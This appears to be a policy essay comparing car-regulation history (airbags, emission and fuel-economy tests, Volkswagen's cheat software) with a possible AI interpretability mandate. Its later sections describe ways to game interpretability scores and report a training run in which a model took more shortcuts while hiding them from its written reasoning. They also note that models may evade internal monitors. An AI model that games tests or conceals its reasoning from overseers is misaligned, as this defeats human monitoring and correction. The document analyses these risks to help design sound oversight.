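Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule gave carmakers extra credit for airbags, but it would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers campaigned for such laws, but too few qualifying laws passed in time.

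By then buyers had become more interested in safety. Mercedes-Benz began offering airbags in 1984, and Chrysler made them standard on its American-built cars in 1988. Abeles and colleagues report that the three big American carmakers sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Sales of cars with airbags were already rising when Congress made airbags compulsory.

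People died because of the delay, though probably fewer than officials predicted. In 1977 the agency estimated that passive protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By August 2003, when more than half of the cars and light trucks on American roads had two airbags, it estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 people in total. The 1977 estimate also covered automatic belts and assumed that few people would wear ordinary ones.

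### Who could move the date

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the airbag with the catalytic converter. The government demanded both from the same companies at almost the same time. Most new cars had converters by 1975, but airbags took longer. Gerard and Lave argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the difference, not complexity or cost. The safety agency could postpone its own airbag rule, but Congress had written the emission deadlines into law, so the EPA could grant only limited relief before carmakers had to ask Congress for more.

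Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box". Carmakers had put both devices on the road by 1975, but the airbag was a complicated system that they and their suppliers still had to develop together. Installing it in a few thousand cars did not show that it could go in every car.

Gerard and Lave's own patent data give their argument some support. After allowing for compliance costs and for car patents in general, companies applied for about 2.6 times as many airbag patents in 1971 as in the study's baseline years. The figure fell to about a fifth of the baseline in 1976, the year of Coleman's suspension, and to less than a tenth in 1983, after the repeal. It returned to the baseline around 1990. Companies seem to have stopped working on airbags when they no longer expected to need them, though GM's poor sales may also have discouraged them. If complexity had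 been the main obstacle, they would probably have kept working on it.

Coleman's finding that airbags were feasible supports the same conclusion. But customers also mattered. Drivers never have to think about a catalytic converter, and GM's converters saved fuel, whereas airbags were expensive and buyers had to want them. Congress can also move a statutory deadline, as it did when it delayed the emission limits by five or six years. That delay was much shorter than the one for airbags, perhaps because each postponement of the emission limits required a public vote or a formal finding.

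### Zero-emission cars and cellulosic fuel

In 1990 California required the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they sold in the state emission-free in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003 (some accounts give 2000 for the last step). Only battery cars could realistically comply. In 1996 the state dropped the first two steps in return for the carmakers' promise of a few thousand demonstration vehicles. It later let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count toward most of the last step, and in 2003 it offered carmakers an alternative that required 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars across the industry by 2008. GM leased out about a thousand of its EV1 electric cars and then scrapped most of them.

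ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) says the retreat happened because carmakers could not produce such cars at a reasonable cost. Puller mentions the suspicion that carmakers instead held back fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation. These explanations are hard to tell apart because, in Kleit's model, a firm that wants relief makes sure it is far from complying. Battery cars did not pass 10% of California's new-car sales until around 2021 or 2022.

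Production of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from materials such as straw and wood, missed the federal quotas by more. In 2007 Congress required refiners and fuel importers to use rising amounts each year, but told the EPA to lower the quota whenever it expected production to fall short. The table gives the early results in millions of gallons.

| Year | Quota in the law | Quota after the EPA lowered it | Fuel that qualified |
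|---|---|---|---|
| **2010** | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| **2011** | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| **2012** | 500 | 10.45 | about 0.02 |

Refiners had to buy credits for fuel that nobody had made. They sued, and in January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the 2012 quota. The EPA had leaned toward a high forecast to encourage the cellulosic fuel industry. The court held that the law required a neutral prediction, and noted that the EPA was fining refiners for their suppliers' failures.

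The ruling doesn't threaten technology-forcing laws in general, since the court was interpreting one clause and distinguished cases where the regulated company develops the technology itself. But a standard that automatically drops to what the industry is expected to achieve can't force much new technology. The penalty was also small. At the 2011 credit price of $1.13 a gallon, the whole quota cost refiners about $7.5 million, while a single commercial plant could cost hundreds of millions. For 2022, the law called for 16 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel, but the EPA required only 630 million. Most of what qualified was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the agency had begun to count as cellulosic in 2014.

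### Would officials halt AI releases?

A deadline would be easier to enforce against AI developers than against carmakers in one respect. A carmaker that missed the 1975 limits would have had no legal new car to sell, whereas a developer could keep selling its old models, so its customers would lose improvements but keep the service they had.

This makes the threat smaller but more believable. In the earlier example, suppose continued sales of old models cut the cost of exclusion from $10 billion to $5 billion, but cut the chance of a suspension from 90 to 50 percent. The research would then be worth 0.4 × $5 billion × 0.5 = $1 billion, more than twice its value under the harsher threat.

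Relief is also more likely because only a few companies build frontier models. If only one complied, a regulator who enforced the rule could give it a monopoly on new models. In Puller's economic model, the regulator sometimes lowers the standard for this reason, which leaves the better firm with little incentive to get ahead of its rivals. Judge Leventhal raised the same concern about Ford and GM in 1973.

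A company with revenues as large as Anthropic's could afford a lot of research, but it could also afford a long campaign for relief from the deadline. Its suppliers and investors would join that campaign, since they have built data centers and raised money on the expectation of better models.

American officials would also worry about China. A long halt could use up whatever lead American developers had, so the argument for suspending the deadline would grow stronger each month. Carmakers had no comparable argument in the 1970s because imported cars had to meet the same limits, whereas an American rule couldn't stop a Chinese company from improving its models at home.

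In 2026, Casar and Sanders want to go further than Amodei, while the Trump administration wants to override some existing state laws. In Kleit's terms, developers would have good reason to expect a president who favored relief and could grant it. A deadline several years away might fall under a different president, who could be more or less willing to grant relief. New administrations reversed the airbag rule in 1977 and again in 1981.

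### Deadlines that might hold

ITIF's list of conditions, drawn from research on environmental rules, includes a credible threat of enforcement and a low chance that higher authorities will force the regulator to relax the rules. ITIF also advises regulators to loosen standards and schedules when appropriate. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but firms that expect the regulator to loosen a rule will doubt its threat to enforce it. Three kinds of regulatory design are meant to reduce this conflict.

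The law could raise the standard in steps, starting with a level that at least one developer can already reach. In an auditing game, investigators might have to find all 5 planted flaws in the first stage, all 14 in the second and all 29 in the third. These results would support claims of detection rates of about 50, 80 and 90 percent.

An easy first step lets the regulator enforce the law at low cost and so show that it is willing to. In Kleit's model, a firm that sees the government give way in the first period does no early work in the second. California's mandate also had stages, but even the first was too hard to meet, so the state's first decision was to retreat. A staged interpretability rule would begin as technology-following and force technology only later, which might be too slow for someone worried about the next few models.

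An interpretability law could copy the suspension clause in the 1970 Clean Air Act, including its requirement of good-faith effort, and improve on it in two ways. It could grant suspensions to individual developers instead of the whole industry, so that a developer that complied would keep some advantage over those that hadn't. It could also make suspensions easier to get the closer a developer was to the standard, so that developers wouldn't be rewarded for missing it by a lot.

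Regulators would need evidence of real effort. Spending is the easiest evidence to produce, but a developer can spend a great deal on unpromising work. Test results over several years would be more useful, along with records of failed approaches and access for outside researchers who could check whether the developer had overlooked something. Even so, honest developers may all remain far from the standard because the science is harder than legislators expected. If the regulator then refused relief to everyone, it would impose a halt that no amount of effort could have prevented.

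Someone also has to decide who qualifies. Kleit's results support giving this decision to an agency that the president can't easily overrule, and the airbag rule shows the danger of leaving it to a cabinet secretary. But an independent agency could stop an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and many voters would want someone they had elected to make that decision.

Instead of facing a ban, a developer that missed the standard could pay a fee and release its model anyway. The government is more likely to collect a fee than to close a market, so the fee can be much smaller than the cost of a ban and still have more effect. In the example, a ban with a 90 percent chance of suspension made the research worth $0.4 billion. A $3 billion fee that was certain to be collected would make it worth 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion, and any such fee above $1 billion would make it worth more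 than the ban did.

Congress took a step toward this approach in 1977. According to the magazine Resources, that year's amendments to the Clean Air Act based penalties for some polluters on what it would have cost them to comply, so that no company could profit from delay. A regulator can't base an interpretability fee on the cost of compliance, because nobody knows what it costs to develop a method that doesn't exist. It could instead charge a share of the new model's revenue, raise that share each year, and spend the money on public research.

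A fee can also fail. If it is too low, developers will treat it as a cost of business, as refiners could with cellulosic credits. If it exceeds what a new model earns, it works as a ban and creates the same pressure for relief. Congress can also weaken it later, as it did with the penalties for missing fuel-economy standards.

The largest drawback of a fee is that it lets developers release models that nobody understands. A legislator who mainly wants more interpretability research can accept that, but one who thinks such a model might cause a catastrophe has to rely on a ban, which a future government may be unwilling to enforce.

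## How carmakers met and gamed fuel-economy and emission tests

A developer that can't get a deadline postponed may still be able to raise its test score without understanding its model any better. Carmakers have similarly spent decades improving their numbers under American fuel-economy rules and in American and European exhaust tests in ways, most of them legal, that did little to save fuel or cut pollution.

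### What the 1975 law achieved

Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in December 1975, two years after an Arab oil embargo pushed up fuel prices. New cars then averaged about 16 miles per gallon (mpg) in laboratory tests. The law required each carmaker's new cars to average 18 mpg in 1978, 20 in 1980 and 27.5 in 1985. A company that fell short owed $5 for every car it sold, for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also handled the airbag rule, ran the program and set lower standards for light trucks.

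| Model year | Standard for cars (mpg) | Average new car (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| **1978** | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| **1980** | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| **1983** | 26.0 | 26.4 |
| **1985** | 27.5 | 27.6 |
| **1988** | 26.0 | 28.8 |

Economists disagree about how much of this rise the law caused. In 1980, when petrol was expensive, new cars beat the standard by more than 4 mpg, so the law can't have been constraining most companies. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution and other critics argued that buyers would have demanded most of the improvement anyway. But mileage kept rising between 1981 and 1988, while the inflation-adjusted price of petrol roughly halved. David Greene of Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared carmakers in a 1990 study and concluded that, for companies close to the limit, the standards mattered perhaps twice as much as fuel prices. A National Research Council committee concluded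 in 2002 that the law had helped keep mileage up after prices fell, though it couldn't separate the two effects exactly. High prices probably explain much of the early rise, and the law explains more of the rise after 1981.

NHTSA cut the standard from 27.5 mpg to 26 mpg for 1986 to 1988 because General Motors and Ford expected to miss it and asked for relief. Chrysler objected because it had met the original standard. Judge Leventhal had worried about this kind of unfairness in 1973.

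The law mostly spread technology that already existed. Carmakers cut the average car's weight by about 1,000 pounds and switched to front-wheel drive, which leaves more room for passengers in a smaller body. Fewer than one in ten new American cars had front-wheel drive in 1975, and more than eight in ten had it by 1990, but Citroën had been mass-producing front-wheel-drive cars since 1934. For later years, the law told officials to set the "maximum feasible" standard, taking cost and available technology into account. This approach was closer to following technology than to forcing it, as the 1970 exhaust limits had done.

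Engineers kept improving engines after the standard stopped rising, but carmakers used the gains to make cars heavier and more powerful. Christopher Knittel, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2011 that mileage could have risen by nearly 60 percent between 1980 and 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. It actually rose by about 15 percent, while average horsepower doubled.

### Cars that counted as trucks

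Congress allowed a separate standard for light trucks because farmers and builders needed these vehicles. From 1996 to 2004 the truck standard was 20.7 mpg, compared with 27.5 for cars, so a carmaker could gain a lot by getting a vehicle classed as a truck.

Suppose a company sells equal numbers of 30-mpg cars, 24-mpg crossovers and 18.5-mpg pickups. The averages below are for vehicles all driven the same distance.

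| | Car average (standard 27.5) | Truck average (standard 20.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossovers count as cars** | 26.7, fails | 18.5, fails |
| **Crossovers count as trucks** | 30.0, passes | 20.9, passes |

By reclassifying the crossover from a car to a truck, the company goes from failing both the car and truck standards to passing both, without saving any fuel. The crossover has the lowest fuel economy of the company's cars but would have the highest of its trucks, so moving it raises both averages.

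Subaru raised the Outback, a station wagon, slightly for the 2005 model year so that it would qualify as a truck. When NHTSA proposed weakening the standards in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), 68 percent of new light vehicles met the definition of a light truck. The agency judged that most of these were impractical off road and of little use for cargo, and that carmakers had given them some features only to fit the definition. It also blamed the separate standards for cars and light trucks for the near disappearance of the station wagon. NHTSA had a reason to stress the existing standards' side effects because it wanted to loosen them, but the sales record fits its account.

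The effect on fuel use was large. The EPA estimates that new vehicles of all kinds went from averaging 22.0 mpg on the road in 1987 to 19.3 in 2004, while light trucks grew from under a third of the market to about half. Some of this would have happened even if a single standard had closed the loophole, because petrol was cheap and many buyers liked sport utility vehicles.

### Credit for fuel that nobody bought

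In 1988 Congress offered carmakers a bonus for cars that could run on either petrol or an alcohol fuel, usually E85, which is about 85 percent ethanol. It hoped that filling stations would start selling the fuel once enough cars could use it. Officials calculated the rating on the assumption that drivers would use each fuel half the time, and they counted only 15 percent of the alcohol fuel:

rated mpg = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ petrol mpg + 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ alcohol mpg)

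A car that got 25 mpg on petrol and 15 on alcohol fuel scored 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.005) = 40 mpg. Yet federal officials found in 2002 that these cars ran on petrol about 99 percent of the time. Many owners had no E85 pump nearby, and some didn't know their cars could use it.

Congress capped the bonus at 1.2 mpg on a company's average, so a company at the cap could fall 1.2 mpg short of the standard and still comply. Congress later phased out the bonus by 2020.

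In 2011, the economists Soren Anderson and James Sallee used the loophole to estimate the cost of tightening the standard. Equipping a car for ethanol cost roughly $100 to $200, so a carmaker that still had room under the cap would not pay much more than that to get the same benefit by saving fuel. Anderson and Sallee calculated that raising the standard by 1 mpg would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle. Regulators rarely know what compliance costs, and they can learn more about it from how companies use a loophole than from the companies' testimony.

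### Targets that loosen as a car grows

Under the original law, every carmaker had to meet the same average mileage, which was harder for companies that sold mainly large cars than for those that sold small ones. NHTSA also believed the standards had pushed companies to make smaller, lighter cars that protected their occupants less well. Since the 2011 model year, it has therefore based each vehicle's mileage target on its footprint, the area of the rectangle between the points where its four tires touch the ground. Vehicles with larger footprints have lower targets.

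Economists call this attribute-based regulation, because compliance depends on a second attribute that the regulator doesn't want to change. The lower target works as a subsidy for size:

reward for one more square foot = fall in the target (mpg) × value of 1 mpg of compliance

If the target falls by 0.5 mpg per square foot and the fine is $170 per mpg of shortfall, the carmaker saves $85 in fines for every square foot it adds.

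Gaming was easier to detect under Japan's rules, because the fuel-economy targets fell in steps as a car's weight rose. In an invented example, a car just under 1,500 kilograms must get 16 kilometers per liter, and a car just over that weight only 14. A 1,490-kilogram car that gets 14.5 fails, but its maker can make it pass by adding 20 kilograms of equipment, even though the added weight makes it use slightly more fuel.

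Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the weights of cars on sale and found clusters of models just above the thresholds. Without the steps, the weights should follow a fairly smooth curve. From the size of these clusters, they estimated that carmakers had made about one model in ten heavier because of the policy, by an average of some 110 kilograms. The extra weight wastes fuel and makes the cars more dangerous to anyone they hit.

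Their theory also finds a benefit in targets that vary with size or weight, which spread the cost of compliance more evenly between companies. This matters most when companies can't trade credits. If a company that beats the standard can sell credits to one that misses it, a single flat target can spread the cost just as well without rewarding heavier cars. In 2025, NHTSA proposed the opposite, keeping the footprint targets but ending credit trading between carmakers.

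There is less direct evidence for the American footprint rule. In 2012, Kate Whitefoot and Steven Skerlos simulated carmakers' design choices and found that the rule could increase average vehicle size by 2 to 32 percent, depending on how much buyers care about size and acceleration. This would lower fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. Leard, Linn and McConnell (2016), in *Fuel Prices, New Vehicle Fuel Economy, and Implications for Attribute-Based Standards*, point out that because a vehicle's requirement depends on its size, the standard for the whole fleet loosens automatically when cheap petrol leads people to buy larger vehicles.

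### A standard without a fine

Since January 2025 the American government has weakened the program openly. Under President Biden, NHTSA set standards that it expected to require an average of about 49 mpg in the 2026 model year and 50.4 by 2031. Fines for carmakers that missed them had risen to as much as $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon they fell short. A company 5 mpg short on a million vehicles would have owed $850 million.

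Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ordered the agency to rescind these standards that January, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025). The administration argues that Congress forbade NHTSA to consider electric cars when deciding what standard is feasible, and that NHTSA considered them anyway when it set the Biden rules.

Congress acted before the agency did, cutting the fine to zero in a July 2025 budget law while the Biden standards remained formally in force. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) describes this as effectively defanging the standards. In February 2026, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) also repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, which had pushed carmakers toward better fuel economy too.

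NHTSA issued its final rule on September 28, 2026, and expects new vehicles to average about 34.9 mpg in 2031. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) calls this a modest rise from 30.1 mpg in 2024. But the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) reports that the rule allows the 2031 fleet to be less efficient than the 2024 fleet. The two sources may use different measures, since averages depend heavily on whether they include electric cars and whether they come from the laboratory or the road.

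The rule also lowers the standards for model years back to 2022, although those cars were already on sale or on the road. This helps companies that missed the old standards. Carmakers' main trade group welcomed the rule as a correction to standards that customer demand didn't support. Sue Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR that the rule would slow progress and make American companies less competitive abroad.

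Environmental groups and a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities each sued on October 2, according to *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Even if a court restores the Biden standards, the fine will stay at zero until Congress changes the law. So a legislature can weaken an interpretability requirement by removing the fine, without changing the test, the pass mark or the deadline.

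### The laboratory and the road

European carmakers needed less political help because their official test grew steadily less like real driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official fuel consumption with the fuel use drivers recorded on fuel-logging websites and the fuel leasing companies paid for. It reported in 2016 that cars in real use burned 9 percent more fuel than the official figure in 2001 and 42 percent more in 2015.

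From 2001 to 2015, the average new car's official carbon dioxide emissions fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometer, or 29 percent. Its emissions on the road, estimated by adding the gap between official and real-world figures, fell from about 185 to 170 grams, or only 8 percent.

Much of this was legal. The test procedure allowed a carmaker to start with a fully charged battery, so the engine didn't burn fuel to charge it. Engineers set the resistance of the laboratory rollers by measuring how far a car coasted on a track, and they could choose a favorable track and well-prepared tires. The old test also included a lot of time at a standstill, which overstated the savings from systems that switch the engine off at a stop. Those systems do save fuel in traffic, so part of the gap came from exaggerating real improvements.

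The European Union began replacing the test in 2017. In German data, the ICCT found that the gap was down to about 8 percent for 2018 cars but back up to 14 percent by 2022, as carmakers learned to exploit the new test too. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use. The first results showed that plug-in hybrids emitted on average 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, largely because owners charged them far less often than the official formula assumed. The American bonus for ethanol was based on a similar overestimate of how often drivers would use the fuel.

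In the United States, carmakers run most mileage tests themselves, and the EPA repeats only a sample. In 2012, after drivers complained, the agency found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the mileage of many of their cars by choosing favorable results from coasting tests. The companies paid a $100 million penalty in 2014 and gave up emission credits worth about twice as much.

### Volkswagen's software

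Volkswagen went beyond exploiting a test and broke the law. In the mid-2000s it wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was much stricter than in Europe. According to the statement of facts the company agreed to when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers realized that they couldn't design an engine that would meet the limit and also attract enough American buyers, so they wrote software to cheat on the emissions test.

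Officials test a car on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds for a known time, and the steering wheel hardly moves. The software monitored signs like these. It ran the emission controls fully when the signs matched a test and cut them back otherwise, which spared the equipment from wear and helped the cars perform as drivers wanted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

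In 1998, seven truck-engine makers agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion after the EPA found that their software saved fuel at highway speeds by letting nitrogen oxide emissions rise. After the settlement, the EPA and California continued to approve new diesel cars based mainly on laboratory tests.

The ICCT exposed Volkswagen by accident, while trying to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. Its reasoning was that diesel cars sold in America passed the tests there, even though the limits were stricter. It paid West Virginia University about $70,000 to test three of them. In 2013 the researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both passed on rollers in a California state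 laboratory.

After road tests revealed high emissions from its diesels, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. In the summer of 2015, they and the EPA refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels for sale until it explained the high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after this refusal, in September.

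About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, buybacks, repairs and compensation. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from the affected cars in the United States would cause about 60 early deaths there.

The BMW's result shows that a carmaker could meet the limit. Volkswagen could have met it with more expensive equipment, but it cheated instead. Companies might be even more tempted to cheat on a standard that nobody knows how to meet.

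### Testing where nobody can prepare

Illegal software explained only part of the pollution. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British government tested 37 popular diesel cars from many makers. It found no other company using software like Volkswagen's, but on the road the newest models emitted about six times the laboratory limit on average. Some carmakers, for example, had designed their emission controls to work less in cold weather, which the laboratory tests missed because they were always run in warm conditions. These carmakers argued that the law let them do this to protect the engine.

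All these cases depended on companies knowing the test in advance. A fixed procedure is fair and gives repeatable results, which the Sixth Circuit required of the airbag dummy, but it also lets engineers design for the procedure. In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers it would add tests that it would not describe to them. The European Union began requiring road tests with portable instruments in 2017, but it first allowed carmakers 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides to give them time to adjust.

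Who does the measuring also matters. Carmakers ran their own tests or paid a laboratory to run them, and a laboratory that wants repeat business has little reason to be strict. The West Virginia researchers didn't depend on the carmakers. They could hire or borrow a car, fit their own instruments and measure the gases that the law was meant to limit. By contrast, outsiders need the developer's help to inspect an AI model's internals.

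## Could a developer pass an interpretability test without understanding the model?

Between 2001 and 2015, European carmakers reduced their cars' carbon dioxide emissions much more in official tests than on the road. A developer could similarly raise a model's interpretability score without understanding the model much better, and inspectors would have no measure as definite as grams of carbon dioxide to check the score against.

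The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar, more general version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and applies the law to AI benchmarks. A benchmark score is informative only while it correlates with the ability it is meant to detect, and companies weaken that correlation when they train on test questions or report only their best results.

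A developer could pass an interpretability test without understanding its model in three ways. It could choose a measure that makes its explanations look better than they are, tune its explanation tool to the score, or train the model until its internals look acceptable. It could do any of these without intending to cheat.

### High scores for a random network

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts, called features, in a model. Researchers usually score these features much as OpenAI scored GPT-2's neurons. A language model describes each feature, and the score depends on how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used such scores as evidence for the method, reporting that learned features consistently scored higher than simpler alternatives, especially in a network's early layers.

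In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores depend on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. These random networks were useless at predicting text. They then trained new autoencoders on the trained and random networks, sampled 100 features from each, and had Llama 3.1 write and test the descriptions. As a control, they also fed the trained models random noise in place of words.

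The control scored close to chance, but the random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones. In the largest model, the results overlapped. An inspector who saw only these scores could not have told which network had been trained.

A random network serves only as a comparison, like the placebo in a drug trial. A patient's recovery is weak evidence for the drug if people who took the placebo recovered just as often.

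Heap and colleagues suggest that the scores may partly reflect structure in the text itself. A random network responds consistently to the word "Tuesday", so an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature even though the network does nothing useful with it. The scores did not capture one difference between random and trained networks. Features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whatever the layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

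So Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something real in a trained model. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found clear gaps in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

Two later studies found measures that do detect learning. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared autoencoders trained in the same way on a small language model and on a random copy of it. A measure of the features' geometry distinguished the two in all ten layers examined, but the study tested only one pair of models. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match related items, such as mathematical statements or medical terms. Learned features clearly beat a random set of the same size in 16 of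 17 comparisons and tied in the other. A regulator could therefore find better measures, but a developer allowed to choose its own could still report one that makes its results look good.

A developer that can choose among several measures is more likely to pass without understanding its model. Suppose a worthless explanation has a 20 percent chance of passing any one of five independent measures. A developer that tries all five and reports the best result has a 67 percent chance of passing, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

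### Credit only for what the tool learned

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made the autoencoder partly random. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and checked some results on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at a random value. In another, they fixed the pattern of inputs that activates each feature. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

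The table compares their headline scores, where 1 is perfect. A regulator could correct for the random baseline by crediting a developer only with its share of the possible improvement:

corrected score = (trained score − partly random score) ÷ (1 − partly random score)

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstructing the model's activity** | 0.85 | 0.79 | 29 percent |
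| **Predicting activity from descriptions** | 0.90 | 0.87 | 23 percent |
| **Detecting a known concept with one feature** | 0.72 | 0.69 | 10 percent |
| **Changing one fact without changing others** | 0.72 | 0.73 | Below zero |

This correction reduces 0.90 to 23 percent, which is probably too harsh because the partly random tools had learned a good deal. The most successful version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room to adapt in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The two stricter versions reconstructed the model's activity much less well, scoring 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the most successful version. A regulator using this correction would have to specify exactly how random the baseline must be.

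Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

Almost all the features they found were common. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because a regulator would especially want to find tendencies that appear only in unusual circumstances. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself.

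### One hundred and one kinds of plural noun

A developer that has to use a particular score can still tune its tool to that score. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined descriptions that experts had written for 722 features in two small models. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82 percent of the features shared a description with at least one other feature. The description "plural nouns" was used for 101 features across 18 layers.

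The experts noted that some of these features responded mainly in algebra, others in scientific writing or in several languages. But the usual scoring method tests only whether a description predicts when its own feature is active. The description "plural nouns" can therefore score well for all 101 features, even though an auditor could not tell from it which feature does what.

McCann argues that a labeling model tuned to score well will tend to write generic descriptions, because they are true of many features. The data don't test this directly, since people wrote the descriptions and nobody tuned them to a score. The collection may also be unusually repetitive, as nearly all of its common descriptions concern grammar. But Bazzani and Mossing observed the predicted effect in a different tool, whose descriptions became less useful to auditors while its reconstruction score kept rising. *Are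 Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that some standard scores fall even as ordinary autoencoder training continues.

McCann proposes testing each description against the features most similar to the one it describes. A judge would see one passage that activates only the described feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and would use the description to tell them apart. If the description fits both equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, this takes roughly 32 times as many judgments as the usual score. A large developer could do this for the features that matter most to safety, but it could then start tuning its descriptions to the new score.

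### Keeping interpretability as a hidden test

The most worrying way to pass without understanding the model is to train it on the test. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on one set of data and keep back a separate test set to see what it has learned. A model trained on the test questions may answer them all correctly but fail on new ones.

Amodei argued in a footnote to his 2025 essay that interpretability should serve as the test set for alignment. Ordinary training might teach a model to appear aligned without being so, and developers can detect this by examining its internals only if they haven't also trained the model on the results of such examinations. He therefore wrote that developers should be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on what interpretability tools find.

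He also warned against using the results too often to decide how to change the training. Each use passes a little information about the test into the model, though much more slowly than training on it directly. Suppose an internal check misses a deceptive model 10 percent of the time. If the model fails, the developer changes the training and tries again. If the deception survives each change and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. When the model passes, the developer may believe it has fixed the problem.

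An interpretability requirement would make such repeated attempts much more likely, because a failure would keep a valuable model off the market. But a developer that finds a real fault must be able to fix it. A regulator could let developers use one set of internal checks to diagnose faults and reserve a different set for certification. It could also limit the number of attempts or require a higher score after each failure.

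### What happened when Google penalized written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't work.

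Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked the model's vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while its behavior was getting worse.

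This was a small run that did not produce a model for release. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The result is strong evidence that penalizing a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less trustworthy, but weaker evidence about the model's internals. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut by choosing different words, but it still has to work out how to take the shortcut, which may leave traces in its activations. A tool that read those traces might have caught many of the 46 silent cases. However, researchers have found that models can sometimes learn to evade internal monitoring too.

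The accident also suggests that inspectors should ask for training records. A developer could train against a safety check and honestly say it never meant to. Inspectors would need the records to find out, because a clean result looks the same whether a model is free of the fault or has learned to hide it.

### Secret and changing tests

Keeping the test secret makes it harder to tune a tool or a model to it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges this argument but points out a drawback. People who can't see what a system is measured by can't fully analyze how it works, and outside critics are often the ones who find a measure's flaws. Heap, Korznikov and McCann could all publish their criticisms because the scoring methods were public.

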